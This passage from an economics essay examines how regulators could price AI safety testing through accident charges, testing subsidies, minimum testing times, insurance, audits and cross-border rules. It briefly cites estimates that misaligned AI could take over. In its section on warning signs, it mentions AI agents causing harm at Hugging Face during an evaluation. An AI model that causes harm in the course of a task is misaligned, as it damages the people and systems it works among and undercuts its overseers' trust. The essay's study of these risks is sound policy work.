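No outsider suffered, whether or not the students cooperated. Charness and colleagues warn that the same kind of promises could help firms collude. An experiment closer to AI testing would hide each player's costs, let players stay out of the deal, and make cheating hard to detect. It would also include people who bear most of the harm but cannot take part in the bargaining.

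## Estimating how large the payment must be

A corrective payment moves a developer from the testing time it would choose by itself to a target. The payment can be a charge per accident or a subsidy per month of testing, and estimating each requires different evidence. The charge grows one for one with the harm that accidents do to others, while the subsidy has to make up for what the developer loses by waiting, so it hardly depends on the size of an accident.

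### Harm sets the charge, delay sets the subsidy

In the running example, the subsidy that leads a developer to the social optimum is

subsidy = business stealing + real loss from delay × (harm to others / total harm)

With $15m of business stealing, a $25m real loss, and $6bn of the $8bn harm falling on others, this gives $33.75m a month, the same rate as before. The harm enters only as a share. Suppose third-party harm is really a hundred times as large:

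| | Third-party harm of $5bn | Third-party harm of $500bn |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per accident | $6bn | $501bn |
| Subsidy per month | $33.75m | $39.9m |
| Best testing time | 5.5 months | 13.8 months |
| Total subsidy per model | $187m | $552m |

The subsidy can't rise above $40m a month, because a developer that gets back the whole cost of waiting has no reason to hurry.

This helps a regulator who has little idea how bad an accident could be less than it seems to, because the last few million dollars of the subsidy decide how long the developer tests. With the $33.75m subsidy, another month of testing costs the developer $6.25m, and it stops when its own savings on accidents fall to that amount. That assumes delay costs $40m a month. If delay costs $44m, the developer pays $10.25m, and if it costs $36m, the developer pays $2.25m. A 10% error in the cost of delay therefore becomes a 64%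 error in the cost the developer acts on.

The next table shows the resulting testing times, assuming the error lies in the real loss. It also includes the $10.8bn charge per accident that corrected for business stealing as well as harm.

| True monthly cost of delay | Best testing time | With the $33.75m subsidy | With the $10.8bn charge | With a fixed requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36m | 5.9 months | 7.6 months | 5.8 months | 5.5 months |
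| $40m | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| $44m | 5.2 months | 4.6 months | 5.4 months | 5.5 months |

The subsidy makes testing time respond too strongly to the cost of delay. Compared with the best testing time, it costs everyone together about $12m more per model if delay is cheaper than expected, and $4m more if delay is more expensive. The fixed requirement costs less than $1m extra in either case. Stopping the payments at 5.5 months prevents the overlong test, but then the time limit largely determines how long developers test, which the price was supposed to do.

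The charge per accident does best in this table. The developer's expected payment falls as testing removes the risk, just as the expected harm to others does, so an error in estimating the cost of delay matters little. But the regulator has to know how much harm an accident does, and the developer has to be able to pay.

### Prices or quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compared these two ways of controlling an activity when the regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs. The regulator can set a price and let the producer decide how much to do, or order a specific amount. If the regulator knew everything, both would give the same result. Weitzman argued that finding the right price takes the same knowledge as finding the right quantity, contrary to the common argument that prices need less information.

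He then worked out which is better when costs are uncertain:

advantage of the price = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the error in marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. The price is better if marginal cost rises more steeply than marginal benefit falls. When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small mistake in the price makes the producer do far too much or far too little.

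Weitzman's extreme case is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply planes would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. It would still be better than offering a price per flight, which might not attract enough planes.

Near the social optimum in the running example, each further month of testing raises the developer's marginal cost, net of its own savings on accidents, by about $3.1m and lowers the marginal benefit to everyone else by about $9.4m. The benefit falls three times as fast as the cost rises because an accident does three times as much harm to others ($6bn) as to the developer ($2bn). A monthly subsidy would beat a fixed testing time only if accidents hurt the developer more than everyone else put together, which seems unlikely for the accidents that worry regulators. With an error of $4m in either direction, the advantage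 of the fixed time is about $5m per model by Weitzman's formula, which is an approximation for small errors. The exact figure is about $7m.

Weitzman found that prices do better when many independent producers supply the same thing, because a uniform price leads the lowest-cost producers to supply most of it. This applies to sulphur dioxide, because a cut by one factory can replace a cut by another. But careful testing at one developer does not make a rival's untested model safe, so having more developers doesn't strengthen the case for a subsidy in the same way.

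Weitzman also found that an error about the benefits harms both methods equally, unless high costs and high benefits tend to go together, in which case quantities gain an advantage. For AI they probably do go together, because the most capable models are both the most profitable to release and the most dangerous. Under a uniform subsidy, developers would cut testing short on those models.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar conclusion for a regulator who lacks different information. This regulator knows the average benefit that an activity brings to others, but not whose participation brings the most. Vaccination is the main example. A subsidy works badly if the people keenest on a vaccine already avoid crowds, because it leaves out the people whose vaccination would do the most good. A regulator who wants the best result in the worst case should therefore require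 a minimum level of the activity or not intervene, even if they could use any schedule of payments. If the regulator knows that the people keenest to take part bring the largest benefits, the best policy is a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit.

For testing, the equivalent question is whether developers inclined to test longest also have the most dangerous models. If cautious developers build the safest models and hurried ones the most dangerous, Kang's result favours a minimum testing time. But Kang assumes that each unit of a person's activity is equally beneficial, whereas testing has diminishing returns.

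Neither result counts against charges for accidents. Kang cites an argument by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that a sufficiently flexible price can work better than regulating quantity. A charge equal to the actual harm is flexible in this sense, because each risk a developer removes lowers the amount it can expect to pay.

### How competition changes the price of a month

The $15m of business stealing in the running example is an assumption. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how large business stealing would have to be to explain a fast race. Gan models the speed of research rather than testing time, but the trade-off is similar, because a slower developer gains safety knowledge and loses ground to its rivals.

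Three developers start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses a fixed share for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Reaching the more advanced AI a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

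Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. The danger is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole race. In the main case, a racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3% (0.083 on that scale, not 8.3 percentage points of probability). This hurdle has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Reduction required for a month's delay |
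|---|---|
| Discounting: later income is worth less | 0.25% |
| Shared hazard: a developer ignores its rivals' losses | 0.5% |
| Contest: delay worsens its odds of the prize | 7.5% |

If a common rule slowed all three developers equally, nobody's odds of winning would change, so only the 0.25% would remain. The rule would also reflect all three developers' losses. The race would take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

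The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with 25%, an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. The hurdle then drops to 1.7%, and the common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 4%.

The contest matters less in this lower case. Removing it first, while developers still ignore one another's losses, closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability in the main case and 69% in the lower one. Removing it last, when developers already count the harm their own research does to rivals, closes only 39% and 20%. The average over the two orders is 65% in the main case and 44% in the lower one. A remedy aimed only at business stealing could therefore leave much of the problem if the danger is smaller than the main case assumes.

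If one developer alone slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

Extra safety work also makes the developers race faster. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing developers increase their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing power. The probability of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of it yields 25% more knowledge, the probability falls to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at an unchanged speed. A subsidy for safety research could therefore lose part of its benefit unless something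 also limits speed.

### The charge these figures imply

Gan doesn't calculate a charge, but the hurdles imply one. Suppose all three developers are moving at the common rule's pace and one considers arriving a month earlier. It would gain 0.25% of its stake from discounting and 2.5% from better odds of winning. The additional danger would cost it 0.08% of its stake. A charge that cancels the net gain is therefore about 2.7% of its stake for each month of earlier arrival. The same figure follows from the difference between the two hurdles, divided by the number of developers:

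(8.25% − 0.25%) / 3 = 2.7%

In the lower case, the monthly charge is (1.7% − 0.25%) / 3, or about 0.5% of what the developer has at stake. For a developer with $100bn at stake, the charge would be $2.7bn a month in the main case and $0.5bn in the lower one.

If the value of a head start stays the same, the number of developers hardly affects the charge, which is about 2.4% with two developers and 2.6% with four. But a small error in the charge has a large effect. A charge of 2.5%, which is 6% too low, would cancel the incentive to get ahead of rivals, but each developer would still ignore its rivals' losses. The race would take 55 months instead of 69, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12% instead of 6%. Above 2.75%, developers would be better off waiting even if another month made nobody safer. The monthly subsidy in the running example has the same weakness, and a limit on speed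 avoids it in both cases.

These charges are illustrative because their inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth to an AI developer. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make that their best choice. A stronger contest is needed to explain why developers would run a more dangerous race, so a lower probability of catastrophe gives a smaller charge.

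The method also stops working at low levels of danger. Below a 12% probability of catastrophe at full speed, developers would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest, so no contest fits the assumption. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are for AI development in general, and a full-speed race could be more dangerous, but a regulator who applied them to a race could not use the model to set a charge.

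The target is also the developers' joint optimum. Gan leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would justify a slower race, and customers' gains from better AI, which would justify a faster one. A regulator acting for the public would have to include both, and might want a charge well above or below 2.7%.

### Probability times loss

An ex-ante charge equals the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. This works for accidents that happen often enough to estimate their probability by counting them. For rare catastrophes, the charge depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check.

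Suppose a release adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the United States. If a life is worth $10m, the figure Jones uses, the expected harm is $10 per person, or about $3.4bn in total. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $34bn. It would be hard to find evidence that distinguishes between the two probabilities.

Expert surveys estimate the risk from AI as a whole, but setting a charge for testing requires an estimate of how much one more month of testing would reduce the risk from one model. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over 100 major releases, each would carry about 0.05%. With the same survey estimate, another month of testing might remove 39% of that 0.05%, as in the running example, or none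 of it, if the danger appeared only after millions of people had used the model.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone has to list the possible catastrophes before anyone can assign them probabilities, and that for advanced AI the list is incomplete. People also tend to assume that the worst future disaster will resemble the worst past one. The paper suggests that one group write detailed scenarios, including what might cause or prevent each disaster, while underwriters separately estimate probabilities and losses. Keeping the groups independent should stop the vividness of a scenario from influencing the underwriters' estimates.

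A regulator could adapt this by asking the underwriters to price every scenario twice, once for a model tested for 1.8 months and once for a model tested for 5.5 months. The difference between the two prices is what the longer testing is worth in that scenario. Even if every price were right, the total of these differences would be too low, since it would leave out the disasters nobody had thought of.

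### What safety is worth to society

Estimates of how much society should spend on AI safety can look like estimates of the payment. Jones derives the best share of GDP, s, from three numbers:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, roughly 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending would be just under 1.8% of GDP.

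Jones's full model gives much larger numbers. In the main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the main case | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
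|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% |
| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then draws the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the draws. In the rest, it is almost always zero, because the risk is small or the money does too little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

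*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts the payment at no less than 10% of consumption a year, even using a risk estimate as low as AI researcher Yann LeCun's. This seems more definite than Jones's result because Growiec and Prettner compare a risky future with one in which the payment has certainly removed the danger, whereas Jones also considers the possibility that the money is wasted.

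Neither estimate gives the sum a developer must receive, which depends on the developer's cost of waiting. In the running example, the subsidy at the social optimum totals $374m for both developers, with one model each. One per cent of US GDP is several hundred times as much, so society could afford to pay for longer testing many times over if the testing removed a meaningful part of the risk Jones describes. Jones's estimates are more useful for deciding whether to look for a remedy than for setting its rate.

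Growiec and Prettner also estimate the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for much faster economic growth. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the limit is 0.28% under standard assumptions about patience and risk aversion. A regulator could use this limit to decide whether to allow a release, without first putting a price on each month of testing.

### Prices from insurers and investors

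If insurers competed to cover AI accidents, their premiums would show what people with money at stake believe about the risk. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers lack the loss data that all pricing requires. The largest risks may never have a premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay, and calls anything much larger all but uninsurable.

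Investors might take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds. They put up money to cover a specified disaster and, if it doesn't happen, get the money back with generous interest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor such bonds and pay more interest if independent assessors consider them less safe. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, so developers would pay 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the bonds could cover $350m to $500m of losses. It presents this as a starting point and suggests that the market could grow to $3bn to $5bn within years.

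Existing bonds for cyberattacks show how hard it would be to infer a probability from such a price. Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, reports that one part of a 2026 bond sponsored by the insurer Beazley had an expected annual loss of 2.05% and paid investors 10.5% on top of the ordinary return. Anyone who treated the 10.5% as the expected loss would overestimate it about fivefold.

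Dividing by a standard multiple doesn't solve this, because the multiple varies between types of bond and over time. According to Artemis, Beazley's three cyber bonds in 2024 paid an average of 10.7 times the expected loss, and those in the first 2026 deal paid 6.8 times. Bonds on property damage paid an average of about 3 times the expected loss in 2025, the rating agency AM Best told Artemis. An AI bond that paid 10.5% could therefore have an expected loss of 1% or 3.5%, depending on which multiple applied. AI Frontiers suggests that if bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. The bonds could also fail to sell because investors didn't understand the contract.

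The contract would be difficult to write. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that AI catastrophe bonds do not exist yet because nobody has agreed on a measurable event to trigger the payout. A service outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little to do with what insured companies lose. If a bond paid out after a harmless outage but not after a serious break-in, its price would reflect the risk of outages rather than the risk of insured losses.

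The sums are also small. In November 2026, Beazley sought $200m or more from its fifth cyber bond, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). An accident in the running example does $6bn of harm to others, so a bond covering the first $500m would give some information about the chance of an accident but little about the other $5.5bn.

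To set a payment for testing, a regulator needs two insurance prices for the same model, one before the extra testing and one after. In the running example, an insurer that charges exactly the expected harm to others would lower its premium from $240m after 1.8 months of testing to $146m after 2.8, so the extra month is worth $94m to other people. If the insurer charged five times the expected harm, the difference would be $472m, and a regulator who used that figure would set the payment far too high. The regulator could still use insurers' quotes to rank kinds of testing by how much they reduce risk, since a multiple that is the same for every developer doesn't change the ranking.

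### What a month of delay costs

A developer's accounts are more useful for setting a subsidy than a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a developer sells $2bn of services a month, a new model would raise sales by 4%, and half of the extra revenue is profit. A month's delay then costs it $40m. If the model would raise sales by 3.6% or 4.4%, the cost is $36m or $44m, the two values that led to 7.6 and 4.6 months of testing under the same subsidy. Few companies could forecast a new product's sales that accurately, and the developer would have a reason to exaggerate.

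Auditors can also use the developer's release date to estimate what delay costs it. A developer that stops testing at its private optimum has judged that another month would cost as much as it would save in expected accident losses. If auditors find that testing was still reducing the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points a month, and an accident would cost the developer $2bn, another month must have cost it $40m. This method has the same weakness as Gan's calculation. If auditors wrongly put the developer's own accident loss at $1bn, they would also underestimate the sales lost to a month's delay, at $20m instead of $40m.

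The regulator also has to separate sales that go to a rival from sales that nobody makes. If all $40m were a real loss, the social optimum would be 4.6 months instead of 5.5, and the right subsidy would be $30m. Contracts that business customers signed with competitors after OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra could help estimate the split. They would be weak evidence, though, because this is a single case and customers may also have reacted to the safety problems behind the decision.

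### Rivals' share prices after an accident

Economists often estimate the damage from an event by looking at share prices. They predict how a company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market that day and attribute the difference between the predicted and actual movement to the news. After an accident at one developer, any fall in its rivals' shares beyond the predicted movement might therefore measure how much the accident harmed them.

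The method works only when effects are large. Suppose a rival is worth $1tn and its shares typically move by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons. That daily movement is $15bn, while the rival harm in the running example is $1bn. Researchers would need about 900 similar accidents to distinguish the harm from ordinary movements with reasonable confidence. They might detect a $50bn loss after one accident, but the estimate would come too late to prevent it.

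A rival's share price also combines effects that a regulator needs to separate. After an accident, a rival may lose orders because customers have become nervous about AI, gain customers from the developer that had the accident, and face stricter regulation. If the gains and losses cancel out, its share price stays flat even though the accident did harm. AI models are also only part of the business at companies like Google and Microsoft. Repair bills and lost orders remain better evidence of harm to rivals, and share prices don't measure harm to people who own no shares.

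### Whether the first developer should pay more

The first release of a new AI capability could do more harm than later ones, whereas a factory's tenth ton of smoke may do about as much harm as its first. The first model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it to attack. By the time a second developer releases a similar model, companies may have repaired the flaws, and criminals may already have access to the first model. A charge based on additional harm would then be higher for the first developer.

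If an accident with the second model did only $1bn of third-party harm instead of $5bn, the second developer's charge per accident would fall from $6bn to $2bn, its best testing time from 5.5 months to 4.2, and its subsidy from $33.75m a month to $27.5m. The subsidy changes much less than the charge, again because it depends mainly on the cost of delay.

A discount for followers would be a mistake if their models were just as likely to escape control or had weaker safeguards. If a follower released its model's weights for anyone to download, it could do more harm than the first developer, which could still block dangerous users. The discount should therefore depend on evidence that the world has become better protected against the particular danger.

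A higher charge for the first developer would also weaken the reward for racing. In Choi and colleagues' model with a perfect test and a 70% market share for the first firm, each firm gains $12m by releasing untested while its rival waits, so a charge slightly above $12m would remove the incentive to go first. But if a firm expects its rival to release too, it gains $22m by releasing at the same time. The charge therefore has to exceed $22m and apply to both firms, because they could avoid a charge on only the first by releasing at the same time.

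But if every developer would rather learn from someone else's release, an extra charge on the first developer to release worsens the excessive waiting in Choi and colleagues' model. A regulator could offset this by paying that developer to publish its test results while still charging it for the additional risk.

### What can be bounded today

Regulators know too little to calculate an exact payment for a real developer, but they can narrow the range. The upper limit is easiest to set, because the subsidy never needs to exceed the developer's private cost of delay, and a regulator with access to the accounts can put a ceiling on that cost. The lower end depends on what users lose by waiting. In the running example, every $4m a month that users lose lowers the right subsidy by $1m, and it reaches zero when they lose $135m. Evidence about users' losses could therefore change the subsidy rate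 far more than a better estimate of catastrophic harm.

For charges after an accident, the regulator can start by adding up documented financial losses, such as repairs, interrupted business and compensation. The total is a lower limit because it leaves out much of the harm to the public. The practical upper limit is what the developer and its insurers can pay. If private insurance runs out in the tens of billions of dollars, raising the charge from $100bn to $500bn will hardly change what a developer does.

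Setting a minimum testing time requires a less precise estimate of harm. If third-party harm is between $5bn and $50bn, the socially optimal testing time in the running example is between 5.5 and 9.3 months. A regulator who trusts only the lower figure can still justify a minimum of 5.5 months, as long as users lose little by waiting and testing works as well as the example assumes. Both conditions are easier to investigate than the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

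The regulator could also offer a single payment for reaching a fixed testing time of 5.5 months. The payment would have to be at least $67m if delay costs the developer $36m a month, $81m if it costs $40m, and $96m if it costs $44m. An offer slightly above $96m would therefore work across this range. It would give the developer up to $30m more than necessary, but the developer would test for 5.5 months in every case, instead of anywhere from 4.6 to 7.6 months under the monthly subsidy. Allowing for a cost of delay 20% above the estimate would raise the offer to about $112m.

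## Running the remedy: measurement, audits and rivals outside the rule

A payment for 5.5 months of testing is worth making only if someone can verify that the developer tested for that long. Charges and minimum testing times also require verification. An authority has to choose what to measure, check the developer's figures, and decide what to do about developers in other countries.

### What to measure

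*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) sets three conditions for the base of a tax meant to change behaviour, where the base is the quantity being taxed. Officials must be able to verify the base from records, it must be close to the harm, and the taxpayer must still be able to reduce it. Company profits meet the first condition but not the second. In the running example, a 25% tax on profits would cut the cost of a month's delay from $40m to $30m. If the developer could deduct accident losses, the tax would also cut its own loss in an accident by the same proportion, from $2bn to $1.5bn, so it would still stop testing at 1.8 months.

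The bases that an authority might use for testing all have weaknesses:

| Base | How closely it tracks risk | How a developer could fake it | What it discourages by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of testing | Loosely | Test slowly, or count idle weeks | Faster testing |
| Money spent on testing | Loosely | Relabel product work | Cheaper tests |
| Tests passed | Well, if the tests are good | Train the model for the tests | Building harder tests |
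| Compute used | Loosely | Split up projects or move them abroad | Large evaluations |
| Tokens sold | Follows use, but ignores testing | Under-report | Harmless use |
| Harm done | Most closely | Hide accidents or dispute their cause | Reporting accidents |

Months of testing are easy to count, but a subsidy for each month rewards slow work. A developer that learned to do 5.5 months of testing in three would lose about $85m of the subsidy, which cancels most of the $100m it would gain by releasing sooner. A fixed payment for completing an agreed set of tests avoids this. The authority also needs a record of the exact version tested, because a developer could change the model afterwards and release an untested version.

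Test results are closer to what the authority cares about. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for AI systems that score well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms may pass the test while changing little about the underlying risk. A pass mark also distorts effort. If scoring 90% saves a developer $60m, a developer at 89% will pay up to $60m for the last point, even if cheaper work elsewhere would remove more risk. The authority could keep some tests secret and replace them often, but it would need staff who can build them.

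Compute is easier to meter. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a trading scheme for AI computing and shows mathematically that profit-maximising companies would use less compute under it. But evaluations also use compute, and a developer short of compute might cut evaluations first. If the authority exempted evaluations, developers would have a reason to describe other work as evaluation. Faivre and Cen also expect firms to restructure to avoid any threshold based on model size or training compute.

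In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a surcharge on the tokens that models process for customers. They want it to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI displaces workers, so it taxes well-tested and untested models alike. It could still lengthen testing a little. If a new model brings in $80m a month and half of that is profit, a tax of 10% of revenue that the developer absorbs would reduce the cost of delay from $40m to $32m a month. The developer would then test for 2.3 months instead of 1.8.

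They prefer tokens to compute partly because computing gets more efficient. If a developer halves the computing needed for an answer, the compute tax on that answer halves too, although the answer replaces as much human work as before. The same objection applies to using compute to measure danger, since a model that needs half the computing can do just as much damage.

Harm is in principle the best base for the charge, and using it requires no judgement about the quality of the tests. But a developer facing a $6bn charge for an accident could save that sum by concealing it. The authority would therefore need a separate penalty for concealment and a way for victims and employees to report accidents.

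### Checking what developers report

Irwin and colleagues propose audits in three stages, carried out by the cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers:

1. The cloud company compares the developer's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays tax on the average token use for its type of model.
3. If the average doesn't work either, the developer has to show auditors how the model generates its answers.

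The first stage is difficult because a developer can count the same text as different numbers of tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or use reasoning tokens that the auditor never sees. Irwin and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved the first two stages, so an authority would currently need the third, which developers can resist on intellectual property grounds. They would apply the same requirements to a company that both builds the model and owns the data centre, but that company would be checking itself.

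Charging for an average token count when auditors can't verify the true one also gives some developers a reason to keep their records unclear. If the average answer takes 1,000 tokens and a developer's model uses 5,000, the developer avoids four-fifths of the tax. The default count should be high enough that developers prefer to prove the true one.

An authority could adapt the three stages to testing. Cloud logs would show when the developer ran its evaluations and how much computing they used. If the records were missing, the authority could assume that the developer had done no testing. With a 10% risk and $6bn of harm to others, the ex-ante charge would then be $600m, compared with $60m for a developer that could prove 4.6 months of testing. Good records would therefore save that developer $540m. Inspectors would need full access only when the records and the test results disagreed.

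AI Frontiers argued in July 2026 that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors. It suggested compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. An authority could also appoint the auditor and bill the developer.

### How often to audit, and how large a penalty

Take a developer that collects the payment for 5.5 months of testing but secretly stops at 1.8. It saves the $81m net cost of the extra testing. As with the bonds between developers, honesty pays if

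chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the lie × penalty > $81m

The penalty here means everything the developer loses when caught, including any money it has to repay. If an audit detects the lie 80% of the time, the authority has these options:

| Share of releases audited | Smallest penalty that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| All | $101m |
| Half | $203m |
| One in five | $506m |
| One in ten | $1,013m |

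Under the monthly subsidy, making the developer repay the full $187m would be enough only if the authority audited at least 54% of releases.

Rare audits with huge penalties save money on auditing, but a developer that can't pay $1bn won't be deterred by a $1bn penalty. Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly condemned 2% of the honest developers they examined, an honest developer would expect to lose about $2m per model at any of these audit rates. That would be a 2% chance of losing about $104m if they audited every release, or a 0.2% chance of losing just over $1bn if they audited one in ten, a risk that might put a small company off developing models altogether. Better detection allows a smaller penalty, which reduces the cost to honest developers.

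Tax offices audit a small sample because they have millions of taxpayers. An AI authority would oversee a few leading developers, each releasing a few major models a year, so it could audit every release. The authority would need more money than governments now provide. Faivre and Cen report that the US standards agency NIST received at least $55m for AI research in 2026, with up to $10m for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Canal's estimate of what unpublished software flaws cost, a single realistic hacking test could use up the whole $10m. Faivre and Cen suggest that the industry fund its own oversight, as US tobacco companies do through fees to their regulator.

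### Signs that the remedy is failing

Higher spending on tests is a bad sign if the tests don't find a larger share of a model's flaws. Counting the flaws found isn't enough to measure that share, because a safer model has fewer to find. Auditors could borrow a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose two teams test the same model separately. The first finds 20 serious flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams found 25, so they would have missed about five.

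If developers double their spending and the estimate of missed flaws stays at five, the extra money has achieved little. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, so auditors should also track serious flaws that users discover after release.

Release dates that don't move are another warning sign. In the running example, the gap between the end of training and release should grow from 1.8 months to 5.5. If developers report 5.5 months of testing but the gap stays the same, they may have relabelled work they were already doing, or they may have started testing during training, which could be a real improvement. The number of flaws discovered after release would help distinguish the two.

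Developers can also shift work to uses that the charge doesn't cover. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on AI services sold to outsiders could encourage companies to build their own AI systems, and that a tax on rented computing could encourage them to build their own data centres. A developer can similarly avoid a charge due only at release by keeping a model unreleased and letting its staff use it for research and programming. A model can still do harm in internal use, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face during an evaluation. An authority could monitor how much computing a developer devotes to its own staff, and make the charge due when anyone first uses the model outside a secure test environment.

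### When a low minimum makes products less safe

A cautious government that starts with a low minimum standard, intending to raise it later, may achieve nothing at first. In the running example, a one-month minimum would have no effect because both developers already test for longer. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum can even do harm when two companies share the work of making a product safe.

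In their model, a base developer builds a general-purpose AI model and an adapter turns it into a product, such as a medical chatbot. Each adds some safety, the product's safety is the sum, and customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version, where the two companies split the revenue equally, their profits are:

base developer's profit = 0.5 × product safety − (base developer's contribution)²

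adapter's profit = 0.5 × product safety − (adapter's contribution)²

Without regulation, the base developer and the adapter each contribute 0.25, and the product's safety is 0.5. If the base developer contributed nothing, the adapter would still contribute only 0.25, and the base developer's profit would fall from 0.19 to 0.125.

Now suppose the law requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4. That looks harmless, because the product already exceeds it. But the base developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the adapter to reach 0.4, since the adapter would rather do all the work than leave the market. Safety falls by a fifth, the base developer earns slightly more, and the adapter loses most of its profit. Using Laufer and colleagues' formulas gives these results:

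| Minimum safety | Base developer's contribution | Adapter's contribution | Product safety | Base developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product: 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product: 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Base model: 0.5, product: 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum safety standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the product lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists for any split that gives both companies a share. They also found the effect in simulations where the companies invested in performance as well as safety.

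Laufer and colleagues propose setting a minimum safety level for each company. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than without regulation. The companies could not have achieved this by promising each other to do more, because once the base developer had done its part, the adapter would have gained by doing less. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

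The model assumes the adapter can make up for whatever the base developer leaves out. A company building a medical chatbot can test its medical advice, but it probably can't remove a base model's ability to break into computers. Real products could therefore be worse than the table suggests if a law regulated only the adapter. The model also leaves out harm to third parties and assumes the regulator can measure safety exactly. Its most useful lesson for testing is that the base developer needs its own minimum standard, even when the law mainly targets particular uses.

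### Developers in other countries

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a national rule binds foreign AI providers only if they sell or operate in the country. Suppose developer A is in a country that charges $6bn per accident, and developer B is elsewhere and pays nothing. A tests for 4.6 months and B for 1.8. This achieves half the benefit of charging both, but A is $111m worse off per model, counting the charge, the delay and its lower accident losses. B is $72m better off because it wins some of A's sales and is less likely to suffer from an accident A causes. If A could escape the charge by releasing from another country, and this cost less than $111m per model, it would leave and the benefit would disappear.

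Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such moves regulatory arbitrage. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on local data centres and company profits to be the most exposed, since developers can shift both. Customers are harder to move, so Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the customer uses them, wherever the data centre is. An authority could likewise charge for untested models where developers sell them.

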